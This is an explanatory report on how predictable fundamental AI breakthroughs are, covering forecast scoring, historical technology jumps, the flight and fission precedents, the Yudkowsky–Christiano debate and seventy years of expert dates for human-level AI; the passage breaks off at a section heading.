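# How predictable fundamental AI breakthroughs are, and whether theoretical progress signals them

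## What counts as a breakthrough, a theory and a signal

Forecasting in artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and when. Researchers can often predict how much a system's error will fall if its makers build a larger version, but large advances are harder to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, concluded that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge.

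In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argued that a mathematical account of how today's AI systems learn is taking shape. They concede that engineers found their present methods mostly by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. This is a reason to doubt that such a theory would signal a breakthrough in what AI can do, though a good theory might change how engineers work. Whether theoretical progress signals breakthroughs also depends on what counts as a breakthrough, a theory and a signal.

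### How an AI system learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units loosely inspired by brain cells. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result. Every connection between two units has a strength, which is a number. These strengths, together with a few similar numbers, are the network's parameters.

An algorithm sets the network's parameters through training. The network produces an answer to an example, and the algorithm measures how wrong the answer is and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. This procedure is called deep learning when the network has many layers. A language model is a network trained this way on text, and a reasoning model is a language model trained further, by trial and reward, to work through a problem at length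 before it answers.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations, according to Bengio and colleagues. Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a system is useful outside the test.

A theory of this process is hard to find because the process has so many parts and because of the way they interact. This is true even though, as Simon and colleagues point out, an experimenter can record every parameter at every step.

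### Breakthroughs and steady improvement

In this report, a fundamental breakthrough is a new method or result that lets AI systems do something that tuning earlier methods had not achieved. The programs that overtook the best human players of the board game Go are an example.

Steady improvement can be very large, so size does not determine whether an advance is a breakthrough. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the biggest models grows about fivefold a year. They also report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of between two and six each year. This second trend, algorithmic progress, can come from many small refinements with no single breakthrough among them, yet even at a factor of three a year it reduces the compute needed more than two-hundredfold in five years. The definition is weak in one respect, because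 it refers to what tuning "had achieved", and someone may show years later that the old method would have achieved the same result with more compute.

A breakthrough can be treated as a jump above a trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), a study of historical technologies, measures the size of a jump by how many years ahead of the previous rate of progress it is. Suppose some quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts looked at 38 trends and found that 12 contained at least one clear jump of a century or more. Its researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the frequency across all technology is probably lower.

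A breakthrough also doesn't always appear as a large jump on a graph. Penicillin produced no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found both a jump and a change of pace in the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. One compound raised the record by 140 years' worth of progress in 1987, and the average yearly gain went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees.

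What counts as a breakthrough in AI depends heavily on how broad a measure one picks. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), general capabilities tend not to show large, sudden jumps. Narrow ones sometimes do. Bengio and colleagues cite the addition of large numbers, at which language models improved abruptly once users prompted them to work step by step. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that some new methods show their worth only at large scale, and that engineers may need years to fit a method to existing hardware. A breakthrough can therefore be dated either to the idea or to the day a system does something new with it.

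The best statistical evidence on the timing of progress comes from Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*. They gathered 6.8 million attempts at some 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks, and counted each attempt that beat the previous best as a record. In all nine fields, records came in bursts separated by long gaps. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

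To explain this, Yin and Wang built a model in which each attempt is either a radical reset, which starts afresh, or an incremental refinement of one component of the current best solution. They describe the result as short-term predictability with long-term unpredictability. In the short term, after a drought of 100 attempts, the chance that it lasts at least another 100 is about one half, and the chance of at least another 300 is about a quarter. In the long term, small early differences grow, so two tasks in the same field may end up far apart.

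Most records in the model are refinements, so its short-term predictability is largely that of steady improvement and is of limited help with breakthroughs. The model has innovators attempt resets at random, with a fixed probability, so it cannot show whether anything outside the run of attempts, such as a theorem, signals that a successful reset is close.

### Five things that go by the name of theory

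Announcements of "a new theory of AI" cover at least five different things.

- A possibility proof establishes that some method can do a task in principle, often without showing how to find the solution or what it would cost.
- A limit result establishes that some method cannot do a task, or cannot do it efficiently.
- A derivation starts from mathematics and ends in an algorithm that engineers can run.
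- An after-the-fact explanation accounts for the success of something that engineers already do.
- An empirical law is a regular numerical pattern that researchers find by measurement, whether or not anyone can explain it.

An empirical law comes from experiments, so it is not strictly a theoretical result, which comes from mathematics. People still call it theory, and it serves many of the purposes that theory serves elsewhere.

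These five differ greatly in what they imply about future breakthroughs. A possibility proof doesn't show when something will be achieved, and it should hardly change a forecast if everyone already believed the thing was possible. A limit result is evidence that a particular approach won't produce a breakthrough, and its value depends on whether real systems satisfy its assumptions. A derivation is the most direct candidate for an early signal, because the mathematics has to exist before the algorithm does. The lead time is the number of years between a theoretical result and the breakthrough that used it.

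A theory developed to explain an existing breakthrough can't have signaled it in advance. Simon and colleagues give the example of the steam engine, which came before the science of thermodynamics and motivated its development. Such a theory can still help with later advances, which is one of the hopes for a theory of deep learning.

The best-known empirical law in AI is the scaling law, which describes how a model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data or compute grows. Simon and colleagues list why this happens, and what determines the curve's steepness, as open questions. They don't consider this a failing, since Kepler and Boyle also found their laws before anyone could derive them. The more serious limitation for a forecaster is that the law predicts only average error, and a further step is needed to predict what the system can do.

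Simon and colleagues also describe how the mix has changed. Early theorists asked which functions a simple network could represent, and later ones asked when learning from a limited sample carries over to new cases. Deep networks then did better than the resulting guarantees could explain, and many theorists turned to describing and explaining what they saw. So a theory announced today is quite likely to be an explanation or an empirical law. Even the practical benefits that Simon and colleagues hope for, such as better performance from the same compute and less trial and error in choosing training settings, seem to be mostly steady improvements.

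### How to score a forecast

Judging claims about who foresaw what requires a way to score forecasts. A single probability forecast is neither right nor wrong unless it is 0% or 100%, so many forecasts have to be judged together. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that when forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

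Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella today. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that also rewards distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. In its common modern form, the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

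Say a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some AI system will pass a certain benchmark by December. If one does, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If none does, it is 0.8², or 0.64. A person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for both outcomes, so its figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

Under this score, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who feigns certainty is "fooling nobody but himself". A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% should expect a score of 0.21 from saying so and a worse score of 0.30 from claiming certainty.

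Forecasting tournaments depend on scores of this kind, and they have identified superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy, usually on politics and economics. No such record exists for the largest AI questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted largely by language models under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do essentially every intellectual task a person can, is an extreme case because a forecast that it will arrive in 2045 may not be scored for decades.

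Getting one big prediction right is poor evidence of an expert's judgment, though people tend to rely on it when there is no record to consult. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, showed with a formal model that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of bad judgment, and found consistent results in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. NYU Stern's short account of the work, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, explains that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare, while people who overreact to what they see predict them often and are occasionally right.

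In a hypothetical example, 90 careful forecasters each answer 100 questions and make one extreme prediction, and half of those predictions come true. Ten reckless forecasters make an extreme prediction on every question, and a tenth of those come true. The careful group has 45 correct extreme predictions and the reckless group has 100. Anyone who chooses whom to trust by picking one of these correct predictions will probably choose a reckless forecaster, although 90% of the forecasters are careful.

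The newspaper survey showed a similar pattern. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell and Fang examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, and the forecasters who had big successes by going against the consensus were the least accurate over the long term. Forecasting interest rates is very different from forecasting AI research, and a bold forecaster may have good reasons, but we can't establish that from one correct forecast without also counting the misses.

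### When a sign is a signal

A theoretical result is a signal only if results like it tend to appear before breakthroughs and are mostly absent otherwise. Finding some mathematics that came before a famous breakthrough is not enough, because that is easy to do in hindsight.

Economists who study financial crises have had to define precisely what counts as a signal. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed monitoring a set of economic indicators and treating an unusual value as a warning that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. A low threshold for "unusual" produces false alarms and a high one misses real crises, so they set each indicator's threshold to balance the two errors. There is no agreed threshold or time window for theoretical results. The window matters a great deal because a theorem stays proved, so without a time limit an old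 theorem precedes every later breakthrough in its field.

The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the sign appears when a breakthrough is near as when it is not. Turning that ratio into a probability also requires a prior, a starting estimate that ideally comes from the base rate, or how often breakthroughs have happened in the past. For AI the base rate is uncertain because fundamental breakthroughs are rare and, as the *International AI Safety Report* observes, data on them are scarce.

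Suppose, using made-up figures, that we look at 1,000 moments in the history of various technologies and find that a breakthrough followed within five years in 100 of them. The prior is then 10%. Suppose also that a striking theoretical result had just appeared in 60 of those 100 cases, and in 270 of the other 900. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A breakthrough followed in 60 of the 330 cases with such a result, so seeing one raises the probability of a breakthrough from 10% to about 18%.

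The calculation is quicker in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives 2 to 9, which is again about 18%. A ratio of 10 would raise the same prior to about 53%, and a ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged. If no striking result has appeared, the estimate drops to 6%, because 40 of the remaining 670 situations led to a breakthrough.

In this example, theory preceded most of the breakthroughs, so a history of only the 100 successes would make theory look like an excellent guide. The 270 other cases make it a less reliable one. Each is a false alarm if people at the time took the result as a sign that a breakthrough was coming. False alarms are much harder to count than successes because few people write about breakthroughs that did not happen.

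## Powered flight and nuclear fission: the precedents most often cited

People who argue that nobody will see a breakthrough in AI coming most often cite powered flight and nuclear fission. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, cited both in 2017. He wrote that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and that the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he ran the first reactor.

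Yudkowsky argued that people forecast "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether the breakthrough is two years away or fifty. He did not claim that such forecasts are always wrong, since people had also called flight decades away when it really was. If he is right, an expert's "decades away" has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's estimate. He added that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else is in a worse position to predict it than Fermi or the Wrights were.

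He also described a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were sure nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60% on them, and the researcher felt confident that none would reach 80 or 90% in that time. Within months, a program had reached about 70%.

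Yudkowsky concluded that there will be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI. The phrase comes from a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. Yudkowsky expected every sign of human-level AI to stay open to dispute, as smoke is. His claim is mainly about when people will agree, so a careful observer could still learn something from those signs.

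### What Wilbur Wright said about 1901

Three versions of Wilbur's forecast circulate. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a web history of the brothers' gliding experiments, quotes his written account, in which he predicted that men would fly "but that it would not be within our lifetime". According to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, he confessed in 1908 to having told Orville it would take fifty years. Orville later recalled the figure as a thousand years, probably an exaggeration that arose in retelling. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so his own two versions roughly agree, and Yudkowsky's figure of fifty years stands.

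All three are recollections of a remark made at a low point, so the famous forecast reflects discouragement more than an estimate. The 1901 glider produced too little lift despite having more than 300 square feet of wing. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the brothers felt almost ready to give up aeronautics until the engineer Octave Chanute invited them to lecture in Chicago, and preparing the talk made Wilbur review everything they had learned.

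Theory had contributed to the discouragement. The brothers calculated lift as *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*, where *S* is the wing's area, *V* the speed of the air, *C* a number for the wing's shape and angle, and *k* a constant known as Smeaton's coefficient. The form of the equation was sound, but the accepted value of *k* was about 0.005 in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, while the true value is near 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with *C* at 0.5, the accepted value gives 300 pounds of lift and the true one gives 198. The Wrights solved the problem by building a small wind tunnel that autumn and taking measurements on some 200 wing shapes.

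Outsiders could see two signs that powered flight might be achievable: engines were getting lighter, and animals already flew. Introducing Wilbur's lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), Chanute told the engineers that the great obstacle had been the lack of a light enough motor. He said that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that a great change had taken place since then. Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* reproduces a deposition in which Wilbur traced the brothers' confidence to the thousands of very different creatures that fly. But animals had flown throughout history, so they gave no hint of when people would. The falling weight of engines did, and it would have been a better guide than the *New York Times*. About two months before the brothers flew, the newspaper reasoned from the evolution of birds that flight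 was one to ten million years away, in an editorial quoted in IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*.

Having flown did not make Wilbur a better forecaster. In a letter of 1 January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Twelve days later Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometer in France. (How independent Farman's machine was is arguable, since French builders knew something of the Wrights' gliders.)

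### From Szilard's idea to Fermi's reactor

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew. Physicists split atoms by firing charged particles at them, but most of the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

That same month, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way around this while crossing a London street. He saw that a chain reaction might be possible if some element released more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department account. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before, has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it.

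If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones (a different *k* from Smeaton's), one neutron becomes *kⁿ* after *n* generations. When *k* is 2, eighty generations produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium, but when *k* is 0.99 the reaction dies out. Szilard could do this simple calculation without knowing of any element that would sustain a chain reaction. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and the Nuclear Museum notes that parts of his 1934 patent were also wrong.

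In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes spending two weeks in Rochester, New York, on experiments with indium, whose odd behavior had raised his hopes of a chain reaction. When the behavior turned out to have an ordinary explanation, he abandoned the idea and wrote to the British Admiralty to suggest withdrawing his patent. Before the letter arrived, he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938.

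Szilard's case supports Yudkowsky's argument better than Fermi's does. By Szilard's account, Fermi at first called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what that meant, he answered ten per cent. Yudkowsky's 90% is the implied probability that there would be no chain reaction. One outcome cannot show that this forecast was badly calibrated. Yudkowsky also remembered Fermi saying that fission power was at least fifty years off, but admitted that he had lost the source. But Szilard had conceived the reaction, wanted it to work and had searched for years, yet he gave up on it within weeks of the discovery that made it possible.

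The reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea and four after the discovery of fission. Szilard knew from theory what property to look for, and Fermi's group later used theory to work out from smaller test piles how large the reactor had to be. But theory did not predict that uranium would split. Hahn and Strassmann discovered that through chemistry, and physicists explained it within weeks. An outsider who had treated the 1933 idea as a signal would have seen no result for five years, and then seen Szilard retract it. The time to revise one's estimate sharply was January 1939, after an experiment had revealed fission.

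### Popper's argument that nobody can predict knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper offered a proof that would settle the question without historical evidence. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, that no scientific method can predict the growth of knowledge, and that therefore nobody can predict the course of history. The proof depends on the second step, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Popper's reason was that anyone who worked out today what scientists will discover tomorrow would have made the discovery today.

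This argument is hard to fault when applied to the content of a discovery, because a complete account of how to build a flying machine is the invention itself. But a prediction of the date need not contain that account, and a forecaster can give the right odds and still be surprised by when the event happens. For example, before every roll, including the last, someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 more. The same person can correctly say at the start that the chance of finishing is 64% within 20 rolls and 95% within 60.

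Breakthroughs are harder to predict than dice rolls because nobody can work out their odds by examining an object, and because, as Yin and Wang found, a long drought makes a further long wait more likely. These are practical difficulties, and Popper's argument does not rule out estimating the odds from past cases. He said himself that it allows some social predictions. It also leaves some room to predict what a discovery will be. Five years before anyone found the missing element, Szilard described what it would have to do.

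### How often technologies jump

Flight and fission are famous partly because they were surprising, so they cannot show how common surprises are. The researcher Paul Christiano and others reply to Yudkowsky that most technologies improve smoothly. The best counts come from the AI Impacts study of historical trends, which *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes. Ten events put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier course, and five more clearly put one ahead by between ten and a hundred years. For 48 others, the trend was too erratic to be sure.

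The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year, or roughly 1% per decade, of a jump worth more than a century of progress. Those jumps still accounted for about 14% of all the progress measured. These rates are probably too high for technology in general because of how the researchers chose their trends. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, reviewed 50 technologies chosen more randomly. He judged that 12 had seen a big jump, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

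Both precedents are among the ten events, but for different reasons. The 1903 Flyer could reach about 30 miles per hour, only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. The jump came in 1919, when an airplane first crossed the Atlantic nonstop, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Airplanes had been getting faster every year, but their speeds didn't count toward the Atlantic record until one could fly that far. Such jumps can be predictable. Anyone plotting the speed and range of aircraft could have foreseen this one, and Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles.

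Nuclear weapons support Yudkowsky's case better than flight does. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. To explain the jump, Grace points to a newly discovered physical phenomenon, a reaction that needs a critical mass, and very heavy spending. Grace also notes that people understood the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. The size of the jump depends on the measure, however, because the bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction.

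Christiano's reasoning is that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that valuable fields attract many people, who use up the easy gains. In a discussion with Ngo and colleagues, he said that the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that this was closely related to why so few people had been working on flight. On this view, a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one but improves faster, so observers get a lot of data before it overtakes the old one.

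Yudkowsky answered that such precursors exist but that an observer may learn very little from them (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Chicago had an almost critical pile about an hour before it had a critical one. The Wrights built prototypes too, but not ones "that flew but 80% slower". The arithmetic of *k* supports his point, since a pile with *k* slightly below 1 contains nearly all the same engineering as one with *k* slightly above 1 but cannot sustain a chain reaction.

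Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether intelligence has a threshold of this kind. Yudkowsky points to chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have built nothing like our technology. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so usefulness should rise more steadily this time. Neither has a second case to check against. Christiano's smooth path would still be fast by ordinary standards. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and he put the chance of being wrong about that at around 30%. The two later recorded different forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which gave the dispute one early test.

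### Byrnes's case for an abrupt new method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, conceded in 2025 that sudden leaps are rare in fields with a lot of money at stake, but argued that AI is heading for one. He describes the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also specify the rest of the body. With that one design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists, and that nobody has yet worked out what it is.

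He thinks language models lack this method and will never match it. Once someone finds it, he expects training to take about a thousandth of the compute that went into the largest language models of 2022. After the method first looks relevant, he guesses developers will need at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years to make it far exceed people at nearly everything. He reasons that language models are useful early because they begin by imitating human writing, while a brain-like system would have to learn nearly everything for itself, so most of the hard work would be over before outsiders saw anything impressive. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it.

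Such a method might exist even though nobody has found it yet. Byrnes mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier, and the chain reaction, which had to wait for nuclear physics. AI may likewise be waiting for some missing piece of understanding. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that such a problem need not have a complicated answer, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find.

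A subtler objection, based on Christiano's way of thinking, is that even a half-finished version of the new method would be useful, and therefore visible, long before it reached human level. Computers could run it faster than a brain does, at larger scale and in many copies. Byrnes answers that a gradual rise needs some bottleneck that takes years to clear, and that he can't think of one. This is a weak reply, since engineers often discover bottlenecks only when they run into them.

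For Byrnes, the cortex shows that a machine could do what a cortex does, just as birds showed the Wrights that flight was possible. But the cortex has been there all along, so it doesn't help predict when someone will build such a machine. Byrnes's estimate was "probably 5 to 25 years", and he added that nobody knows. Theory would not give much warning either. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and the simulations built on them are toy models. Byrnes's test of a correct and complete theory is whether programmers could turn it into a simulation that does what a cortex does, so proof that a theory was right would come at almost the same time as the breakthrough.

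## Seventy years of expert dates for human-level AI

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the earliest of those dates passed long ago. Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years is a recent example.

### What the founders predicted

In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". In the lecture, which he wrote with the computer scientist Allen Newell, Simon and Newell predicted four developments within ten years (*Heuristic Problem Solving*, 1958; reproduced in Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). A computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Critics would accept a computer's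 music as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but they gave no date for this.

Chess took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected to the predictions at once. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up his complaint as a charge that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Simon still defended them in Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails, where he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again.

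Simon and Newell were confident because they believed they had the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving, in which people use rules of thumb because no exact procedure exists. They thought any large, fast computer could use the same methods, although they admitted that there were still very few working examples. Their theory was psychological rather than mathematical, but it otherwise fits the description of a false alarm well, since they took a theoretical advance as a sign that machines would soon do what people do.

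Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". It is often dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. But people could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do all of them, so this caveat does not clearly narrow Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, and no such machines existed by 1980.

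The mathematician I. J. Good revised his dates over the years. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he guessed that a machine that could design better machines would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The most extreme forecast attributed to him, in a 1970 *Life* magazine article, is that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said this, and the article is unreliable in other ways.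 Its writer called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely travel down a straight corridor was capable of roaming the Moon for months.

Muehlhauser concluded that people now commonly exaggerate the hype of this period, although the real forecasts were still optimistic. Some well-informed people also had doubts. At a panel in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, responded to Minsky's bets on what computers would do by asking, "how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function, a description that fits neural networks. Yet in 1963 Shannon expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

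Muehlhauser guesses that, as an outsider at the time, he might well have agreed with the optimists after 15 hours of talking mostly to them, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after 40 hours of study. He admits that he can't know this, because he read the old arguments already knowing how things turned out.

By the early 1970s, experts had become more cautious. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. A later collection of forecasts contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolating the growth of computer power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs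 that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field.

The caution was still common in 2006. At a conference that year for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 50 of them chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never".

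### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the dangers of AI, had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of those predictions to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

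The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions as coming from experts, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that nothing distinguished experts' predictions from anyone else's. They also found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

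The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It did have a label, "expert authority", for how someone had arrived at a prediction, and exactly 62 entries had that label. The comparison therefore counted experts who gave reasons as non-experts. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made this mistake.

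Armstrong then counted the predictions again by type of person, using a slightly wider range of 10 to 25 years ahead. That range included 54% of the predictions by researchers who aim directly at general intelligence, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by everyone else. So the predictions do cluster, but much less among other AI researchers than the joke implies. The groups are small, so these percentages are rough.

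The collection has other faults. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and survey results that the collectors had entered as single predictions, made some additions, and ended up with 65 entries. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collectors may have found the people their own circle knew. People who volunteer a date in public may also differ from those who keep quiet. AI Impacts compared the collection with surveys of similar people and found that the publicly stated dates were roughly a decade earlier.

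Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between progress by grind, which takes a great deal of work and money, and progress by insight, which takes an unexpected idea, still holds. People predict grind fairly well and insight badly. Anyone who uses the growth of computer power to predict when human-level AI will arrive is assuming that only grind remains, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no argument for that assumption.

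### The surveys

A survey avoids some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to ask. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied (31%). They asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The largest group among those 170 people, 72 of them, had attended conferences on building general intelligence. In that group, 65% of those invited replied, compared with 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, meaning they were among the 100 most cited. The median date among those 29 was 2050.

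Müller and Bostrom also asked experts which lines of research would contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, and 33% chose methods that were still completely unknown. Artificial neural networks came fourth with 40%, so the experts as a group had not singled out the approach that was about to take over the field.

The largest series of surveys began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). AI Impacts repeated the survey in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran it again in October 2023 with six publication venues instead of two (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). All three surveys used a stricter definition of human-level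 AI than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Survey | Responses | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
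| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for all tasks as 2059 and later recalculated it.)

Each of these dates is the year in which the average of the respondents' forecasts reached 50%. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to those points before averaging the curves. People often call the resulting dates medians, but they are not the middle respondent's answer.

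### The same event, decades apart

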